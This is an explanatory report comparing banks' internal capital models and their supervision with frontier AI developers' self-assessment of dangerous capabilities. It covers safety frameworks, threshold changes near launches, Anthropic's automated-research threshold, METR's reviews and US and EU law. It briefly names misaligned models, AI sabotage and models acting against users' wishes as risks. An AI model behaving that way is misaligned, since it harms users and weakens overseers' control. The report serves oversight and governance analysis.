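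The level of the floor was controversial from the start. In 2016 the Committee was considering a range of 60% to 90%, and Credit Suisse estimated that a 70% floor could lower its capital ratio by up to two percentage points. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* argued that a high floor would make models pointless, because banks would have to pay for them and get little in return.

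### Dates in the EU and Britain

Governments have applied these rules slowly, and the market-risk part slowest of all:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the package | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| New standardised approach for market risk | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| New internal models for market risk | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Output floor | 50% in 2025, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Rising to 72.5% in 2030 |

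The EU postponed its market-risk rules twice, by a year each time, because it did not want its banks to face higher capital charges before American ones did. It also softened the output floor by letting banks use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company until the end of 2032, if they estimate its yearly default probability at 0.5% or less. A bank's own estimate therefore affects the floor that regulators designed to limit the effect of such estimates. In the German data from 2008 to 2012, borrowers with reported probabilities in this range defaulted several times as often as banks had predicted.

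### How many banks still want models

The editorial *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB* described European banks' plans in about 2022. One of the world's largest banks intended to give up market-risk models altogether. Two others expected every bank to move at least some desks to the standardised approach, and very few to keep models for more than half of their desks.

Take-up was even lower than this suggested. As the rules came into force, Risk.net knew of only four banks that were applying to use the new models, according to *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction*. The European Banking Authority's 2025 exercise included 43 EU banks with approved models under the old rules. The two counts cover different groups of banks, and some banks may apply later, but these factors don't fully explain such a large gap. Temporary relief that the EU granted in June 2026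 did little to change banks' minds.

Cost explains much of the banks' reluctance. A bank has to pay for data, validation and quarterly tests on every desk, and a desk can still fail them in a turbulent year, when capital is scarce. If a model would save a desk $50 million of capital, and capital costs six percentage points a year more than debt, the saving is worth $3 million a year. A team of modellers and their systems can easily cost that much. Applying therefore still makes good sense for large desks but almost none for small ones.

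Regulators meant the tests to select the most accurate models, but because of the cost, banks keep internal models for desks that are large and easy to model. The low take-up therefore does not show that the remaining models are better.

### The American proposals of 2023 and 2026

American regulators published their first version of the package in July 2023. It would have covered every bank with at least $100 billion of assets. It would have ended internal models for loans and operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and failed systems) but kept them for market risk on approved trading desks. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the agencies estimated that it would raise the affected banks' core capital requirements by 16%. After strong opposition from banks, the Federal Reserve outlined a milder plan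 in 2024 that would raise requirements for the largest banks by 9%.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new one, mainly for the nine largest and most international banks. It also ends models for loans and operational risk and keeps them, with approval, for market risk:

| | Rules in force | 2023 proposal | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Models and a standard formula, whichever is stricter overall | Standard formula | Standard formula |
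| Operational risk | Models, in one of the two calculations | Standard formula | Standard formula |
| Market risk | Models for the whole bank | Models for approved desks | Models for approved desks |
| Output floor | None, but banks must pass both calculations | 72.5% | None |

Ending the use of models for loans is a smaller change than it looks, because the largest American banks already have to calculate their requirements both with models and under the standardised approach. They must then comply with the more stringent result, as the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains. The agencies' estimates, which Debevoise reproduces, put the nine banks' risk-weighted assets at $7,673 billion under the standardised calculation and $7,362 billion under the one with models for loans and operational risk. The standardised figure was higher, so the models were not determining the requirement for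 the group as a whole.

The proposal would still rely on a bank's own judgement in one place. A loan to an "investment grade" company would get a risk weight of 65% instead of 100%, and the bank would use its own rating system to decide whether the company qualifies. On a $100 million loan, an investment grade rating would reduce required capital by $2.8 million. The 2023 version also required the company to have publicly traded securities, which an outsider could check. The new version requires annual independent validation and a comparison with outside information. Deciding whether a company is investment grade is much simpler than modelling its probability of default, but the incentive to rate too generously is now concentrated on borrowers near the boundary.

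Dropping the output floor caused more argument. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that it was among the changes fuelling calls for similar treatment in Europe. Yet a floor on total RWA, set at 72.5% of the standardised result, would rarely have affected American banks, because market risk was the only large item they could still model. On the agencies' figures, the nine banks' other RWA comes to about $7,300 billion. Even if their standardised market-risk RWA were $856 billion and their models produced a figure of zero, their total would be about 90% of the standardised result. A bank whose models halved its market-risk figure would reach the floor only if market risk made up more than 55% of its standardised RWA. A floor for market risk alone would have constrained banks, but the 2023 proposal did not contain one.

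The new proposal would instead cap capital under the models approach at the standardised amount in certain circumstances. This would remove a bank's incentive to give up a model that produces a higher figure than the standardised formula. However, where the cap applied, the bank's required capital would not rise above the standardised amount to cover risks that the model includes and the formula omits.

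If a bank lowered its capital requirement by moving a position between its trading and lending books, the proposed rule would make it add the whole saving back. Simpson Thacher explains that the agencies expect such moves to be extremely rare and would make them irrevocable. JPMorgan's traders considered a similar move in March 2012, when they discussed dividing index positions between two capital charges. The proposed rule would not have stopped them, because it covers only the boundary between the trading and lending books, but the same remedy would work for any boundary.

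#### Cost and status

The agencies estimate that the new market-risk rules would raise the nine banks' market-risk RWA by 21%, from $453 billion to $546 billion. Three industry associations expected a larger increase, based on a study with the eight largest banks. FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal* reports their estimates as 30% with a mixture of models and formulas and 89% with formulas alone. The associations were arguing for lower requirements, and neither estimate can be checked until banks choose which desks to model.

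If the industry's figures are roughly right, American banks have a strong reason to seek approval. The difference between 89% and 30% of the agencies' $453 billion is $267 billion of risk-weighted assets, or about $21 billion of capital at 8%. This could make take-up higher than in Europe, but the banks would also have a lot to lose if a desk failed its tests.

The whole March proposal would raise the largest banks' core capital requirements by 1.4%, but the agencies expect a fall of 4.8% once changes to surcharges and stress tests are included. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one for the package. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, called its departures from the Basel agreement modest, while Michael Barr, who voted against it, counted "over 20 material downward deviations" (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory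 Capital Requirements*). Barr also wanted to keep the existing standardised calculation as a floor. In a statement cited by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, he linked this to the Collins Amendment, a 2010 law that makes the capital rules for banks in general a minimum for the largest ones.

The rules were still not final in early December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*. The March proposal gave no starting date, and the industry associations asked for one no earlier than January 2028. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get money and staff for the work.

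### JPMorgan's exceptions in 2025

Until the new rules start, American banks calculate market-risk capital with VaR and the 1996 backtesting multiplier. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, JPMorgan's losses exceeded its VaR on two days in the second quarter of 2025, when President Trump's tariffs shook the markets. The losses on those days totaled $188 million. It was the bank's third quarter in a row with a cluster of such exceptions, and its multiplier rose from 3 to 3.5.

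Global Trading presented the increase in the bank's multiplier from 3 to 3.5 as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve, but people familiar with the bank replied that it was automatic. The official table supports them, since it sets a multiplier of 3.5 for six exceptions in 250 days. An accurate 99% VaR model would have six or more exceptions in about 4% of years if the days were independent. The 17% increase is also about the right size. If six exceptions mean that the VaR covers only 97.6% of days, it would have to be about 18% higher to cover 99%.

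Bankers blamed the April tariffs. Goldman Sachs also had two exceptions in the quarter and Morgan Stanley had one, so a shock to the whole market was clearly part of the cause. But JPMorgan's earlier exceptions came before the tariffs. JPMorgan could have exceptions while earning an average of $139 million a day from trading that quarter because American backtests leave out fees and trading during the day, which produce much of that revenue.

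The old penalty worked as its designers intended in this case, which involved a moderate error at a healthy bank. The bank had to hold more capital, and nobody had to prove that the model was bad or that anyone had meant to understate the risk.

### Common formulas or banks' own models

Banks can game a formula as well as a model, as they did with 364-day credit lines under the 1988 accord. To exploit a formula, a bank has to change what it owns or the contracts it signs, which a supervisor can see in its accounts, whereas it can exploit a model by changing only the measurement. A supervisor can't tell from one bank's low default estimate whether the borrower is safe or the bank is optimistic. When many banks exploit the same formula, regulators can identify the faulty rule and change it for everyone.

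In 2012 Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England studied about 100 large banks before the financial crisis. They found that the leverage ratio, a simple formula that divides capital by total assets, predicted which banks would fail better than the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (RWA). The leverage ratio ignores risk, so it would be a bad guide if it were the only requirement, because banks would then fill their balance sheets with the riskiest assets they could find.

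The more serious danger of a common formula is that it lets every bank hold the same assets with little capital. EU rules let banks hold euro-area government bonds without setting aside capital against them, and many banks bought Greek ones. In 2012 private holders of Greek bonds gave up more than half of the bonds' face value. Banks that use different models are less likely to make the same mistake. GlobalCapital made this argument in 2016, and noted that the Basel Committee claimed to value differences between models while its rules removed them.

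In practice, models have provided less variety than this argument requires, because VaR rises at most banks at once when markets become volatile. The argument is stronger for loans, where banks know different things about their borrowers, than for trading positions that every bank measures with the same market prices.

Formulas also go out of date. The standardised approach to market risk assumes price movements taken largely from the 2008 crisis. By early 2022, nine of 32 large European and North American banks had found that the Covid-19 shock of 2020 was a worse period for their portfolios, according to *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*. Banks could switch their models to the new period within months, whereas regulators began the present reform in 2012 and had not finished it in December 2026. An outdated formula can also be too strict. Banks' main derivatives association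 complained that the charge for carbon permits was based on the market before it had matured.

Many regulators therefore require banks to meet three capital requirements at once, based on a model, a formula and a leverage ratio. This works only if the simple measures are strict enough. Before November 2025, the leverage rules required the largest American banks, taken together, to hold 99% as much capital as the risk-based rules did, so a bank that reported lower risk-weighted assets could reduce its capital only slightly. The agencies then relaxed the leverage rules. If all the 2026 proposals took effect, the leverage requirement would be 81% of the risk-based one, which could then fall by almost a fifth before the leverage requirement became the higher of the two.

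Removing models from the capital rules has another drawback, because banks still need them. A trading desk can't set its limits with a formula that regulators calibrated to 2008 and revise once a decade. When a bank uses its model to calculate capital, a supervisor has to approve the model and can see its exceptions every quarter. If the bank gives up that approval, outsiders examine the model it uses for limits less closely, even though the bank still has reasons to want a low risk estimate.

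## How AI developers assess the risks of their own models, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, don't need anyone's approval for the tests they use to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Banks, by contrast, need their supervisor's approval before they can use their own models to calculate capital. The main AI developers each follow a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs based on its abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

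### How a safety framework works

The developer begins by naming the abilities that could do great harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, covers four of them:

- helping people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- helping well-funded teams to develop new ones
- sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily
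- automating research, above all AI research itself

For each ability, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level at which it should have stronger safeguards in place. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

The developer can't directly measure how much its model would help someone build a weapon, because it can't ask people to build one. Its staff instead design substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, or trials that compare people using the model with people using only the internet. They must then decide what result counts as significant help. Suppose people without the model complete 25% of the steps in a planning exercise and people with it complete 40%. The definition doesn't specify whether an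 increase of 15 percentage points counts as significant help. If each group has ten people whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be zero or more than 30 points.

Many tests are informative only when the model fails. A model that can't do a simple task required for the dangerous activity is probably below the threshold, but the developer learns little from a pass because the real activity is much harder than the test. Once models pass a test easily, it is "saturated", and the developer has to build a harder one or rely on its staff's judgement.

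Executives then decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The developer can also amend the framework. Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had amended it four times by 8 July.

### Who decides and who can overrule them

All three frameworks leave the assessment with the developer's own staff, but they give different people the last word:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
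|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the results | Internal experts, usually with some outside feedback | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | Internal governance councils |
| Check on the decision | The board and a trust receive it afterwards, and must approve it in one special case | The board can reverse it | None outside the company |

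OpenAI's board has the clearest power to intervene. As part of an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI confirmed that the board's safety committee could halt a release.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the Trust must approve a report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

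On 29 April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. But the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them, as *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes from the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, proposes changes to the company's scaling policy with the chief executive, and decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, held the post in 2026. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously to someone other than the officer, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but under the policy this check does not cover whether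 Anthropic's conclusions were right.

### Changes made close to a launch

Developers have several times changed a threshold, a test or a required safeguard shortly before a launch:

| Date | Change | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval for repeating its tests from three months to six | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability and lets itself relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April |
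| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the range of insiders that its security must withstand | Claude Opus 4, 22 May |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI interprets a safeguard requirement as not applying to a new model | GPT-5.3-Codex, the same day |

Anthropic and OpenAI revised their frameworks four times between October 2024 and May 2025, and three of those revisions came within eight days before a launch. If a developer launches an important model every two months, a revision on a random date has about a 13% chance of falling within the eight days before a launch. The chance that at least three out of four would do so is below 1%. This calculation slightly understates the probability of coincidence, because the eight-day window was chosen to fit the cases, but coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. One innocent explanation is that a developer wants to finish a revision in time to assess its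 next model under the new text.

Anthropic said it extended the testing interval to avoid rushed, low-quality work, which is a sensible reason. OpenAI's 2023 framework had allowed it to release models rated "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating it had given earlier models. The April 2025 version covered persuasion only through usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning. The new o3 model would probably have passed under the old version too. OpenAI's clause about rivals was a larger change in principle. The company must announce when it uses the clause and must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It did not need the clause for o3.

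Anthropic's May 2025 change to its stricter security standard mattered more. The standard, which first applied to Claude Opus 4, had listed the company's own employees among the people who should not be able to steal the model. The revision excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had or could request access to the systems that process the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement a week before it had to meet it. Without an outside audit, nobody outside the company could tell whether it would have met the original requirement.

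The same launch is also evidence in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but applied the stricter standard because it could no longer rule this out. A developer that only wanted to avoid safeguards would have waited for clearer proof. OpenAI took the same precaution over biological weapons when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI disputed the meaning of its framework rather than changing the text. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under the framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting on its own against its users' wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It called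 the wording ambiguous and said it would clarify it. OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start, but only OpenAI was in a position to settle the question before the launch.

The biggest revision came in February 2026 and was not tied to one launch. Anthropic gave up its commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its new policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

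Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic had abandoned. The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company can use these reports to say that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. The reports became more important because the decision to proceed now depends on the judgements in them instead of a fixed rule.

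### The threshold for automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangerous abilities sooner, so Anthropic has a separate threshold for it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it "observes or expects" AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

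Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power normally grows threefold in a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years at that rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold is reaching that gain in one year.

This requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, and since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must run three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose that

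rate of algorithmic progress = √(researchers' labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress through labour alone then takes nine times as much labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by 41% and overall progress by only about 20%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) similarly calculated that doubling overall progress would take four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times after several months, as easy ideas run out.

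The result also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic has to compare current progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. If a capability score rose by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its fastest sustained period, a current rise of 20 points is 2.0 times the average but 1.7 times the fastest rate. Someone who wants the result to fall above or below the threshold can find reasonable arguments for a baseline that puts it there.

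Anthropic changed this threshold shortly before applying it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the company's previous report in February. The latest version of the policy took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the model assessments in the August report. The timing alone doesn't show that the change made the threshold harder to reach, and counting progress that Anthropic only expects makes it easier to reach.

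### The August 2026 risk report

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged that Anthropic's first risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence because it had too few participants and poorly designed questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

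People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people's estimates of their own speed more reliable.

The second report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

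The report also corrected a mistake in the February one. For eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters that block requests about biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had not noticed this in February, so its verdict relied on filters that were partly switched off. In August it revised that verdict for the worse. Testing the model itself would not reveal this kind of error, because the fault was in how the company operated the filters. Anthropic found the gap and published it, which is a point in favour of regular reports, even ones that a company writes about itself.

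On automated research, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that AI wrote a large majority of the code in its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI significantly sped up its research but did not yet double its speed.

METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. By the policy's example, that corresponds to a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.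 The uncertainty in any such estimate is much larger than this difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". It also considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

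The public wording was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and how seriously the company took the possibility that it had crossed it. These omissions made the acceleration look smaller and the company's judgement look firmer than they were.

Anthropic had no obvious reason to do this on purpose. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige it to stop. The clearest new duty is to commission an outside review if a report covers a model above the threshold and omits important information, and Anthropic had begun giving METR access two days before it published the report. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and according to Mowshowitz, its filing presented AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan, so investors might have welcomed faster progress. But admitting to a dramatic acceleration could have led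 governments and the public to press the company to slow down.

### METR's November assessment

Alongside its review, METR published its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its access lasted from 12 August to 29 October and included internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

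METR's terms had also changed during the autumn:

| METR's publication in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on the Claude Mythos 5.1 model | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and its own tests over ten business days | Could edit METR's draft, subject to METR's agreement |
| 20 October, on misalignment in the August report | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
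| 5 November, on the speed of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) disclosed the September arrangement in a note at the top of its summary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did the same in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, adding that Anthropic had made no redactions and that their conclusions had not changed. For the November work, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and could say where Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on that material.

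Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger.

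Outsiders would have arrived at a lower figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models. With only public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably been important in late 2025. Staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, noted that this closely matched her estimate that doubling progress takes about ten times the labour. The match is weak support because staff answered the polls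 with emoji reactions and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

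If accelerating AI research is dangerous, publishing details of how a leading developer does it could increase the danger by helping rivals do the same. But those details are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would want to keep them secret even if there were no danger. An outside reader can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons.

METR is more independent than a paid consultant because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). However, AI companies let it use their models for free, and it can do this kind of work only if they give it access. METR still found fault with the February and August reports, which suggests that this dependence has not made it reluctant to criticize.

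### The statement of 10 November

In the first week of November, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra wrote that, judging by METR's findings and the policy's wording, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

In a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, the company said it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again and declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

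Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The July text of the policy covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the company did not have to stretch the policy's wording. If Anthropic had waited until past data clearly showed the doubling, it would have acknowledged the acceleration months after it began.

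However, forecasts are harder to check than measurements. Anthropic's evidence includes predictions about models that don't exist yet. METR saw forecasts for one future model, but the public has not. A developer could also use forecasts to put off a declaration, either by describing an observed doubling of progress as temporary or by predicting a slowdown.

Anthropic's current obligations are partly open to interpretation. The policy's plans for a developer past this threshold call for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider. Another section requires Anthropic to commission a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that its newest model has probably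 not crossed it. The first passage suggests that outside review is now required, but the second can be read to mean that it is not. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for settling such questions.

In the policy, Anthropic also promises to delay development if necessary, but only while it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second condition will be difficult to meet because OpenAI and Google are close behind.

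### What the law requires

There is no general federal law on these assessments in the United States, where President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Three states have passed laws of their own, and the EU regulates the same companies when they offer their models in Europe:

| Law | In force | Who assesses the model | Disclosure of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
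| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | Publishes material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | Similar to California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | The developer, with an independent audit every year from 2028 | Publishes its framework, as in California |
| EU, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | Under a voluntary code, sends changes and reasons to the Commission's AI Office |

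SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders were involved in that assessment. Developers set their own thresholds and may do all the testing themselves. The law adds a penalty of up to $1 million for developers that break their own frameworks or make materially false statements about the risks. The Midas Project could therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise, over GPT-5.3-Codex.

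The 30-day rule is the closest thing in American law to a duty to disclose changes of method, but it has two large gaps. First, a developer can amend its framework the day before a launch and explain the change four weeks later. Second, the rule covers only the framework, which may describe the tests only in general terms, so a developer may be able to replace a hard test with an easier one, or raise the score that counts as dangerous, without amending the framework.

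The law also does not necessarily cover the policies that attract the most attention. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53, the California law, in separate compliance documents. The threshold that Anthropic declared crossed in November is in the voluntary policy, so the company could change that threshold without necessarily amending anything that SB 53 covers.

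New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The main difference is that New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. In 2026, Anthropic amended its policy four times in under five months. At that pace, a developer could revise its framework several times between audits.

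EU law requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, test it against attack and reduce the risks it finds. The law presumes systemic risk when a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed also requires them to involve independent evaluators in most cases and to log how and why they changed their frameworks. The companies must send this log to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but need not publish it in full.

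Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for this purpose. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the four laws, only the EU's lets a public authority run its own tests and compare the results with the developer's.

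## Which lessons from banking apply to AI developers

In January 2012 the traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office needed a lower risk figure, and an analyst who reported to their supervisor built the risk model that produced it. An AI developer's staff are in a position similar to the analyst's when they test an AI model that the company wants to launch. Researchers, officials and some developers have proposed controls like those on banks. A developer could adopt some on its own, but others would need a new regulator or an agreement among rivals.

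### Validation by people who don't gain from the result

SR 11-7, the 2011 American guidance on model risk, called for validators with no stake in the result. A developer that followed this guidance would separate the staff who judge a model's dangers from those responsible for launching it, and would also let outsiders repeat the most important tests.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access "comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI. Supervisors of the largest American banks similarly base examiners inside the banks.

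JPMorgan's Model Review Group was independent, but it still approved the new value-at-risk (VaR) model without properly comparing it with the old one. An evaluator inside an AI company is in an even weaker position if the company chose the evaluator and can end the arrangement.

The company may also control what the evaluator publishes. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same view. Embedded evaluators should at least have the right to publish their verdict, and how much it differs from the company's, without anyone's permission.

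### Old and new tests side by side

The 2011 guidance also told banks to compare a revised model with the old one before switching. AI developers have to replace their tests much more often than banks replace their risk models, because new AI models soon pass nearly all the old tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a test whose hardest tasks are four times as long as those today's models can complete will be out of date in about seven months.

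A developer can make the comparison easily because it can keep its older models and run any new test on them. Suppose that its old test had a danger threshold of 50%, and that three existing models score as follows:

| Model | Old test | New, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 45% |

Model B is exactly at the old threshold, so the equivalent threshold on the new test is 20%. If the developer keeps the threshold at 50%, model C counts as safe, although it was far above the threshold on the old test. JPMorgan made this mistake when it left the CIO's limit at $95 million after the new model had halved the VaR.

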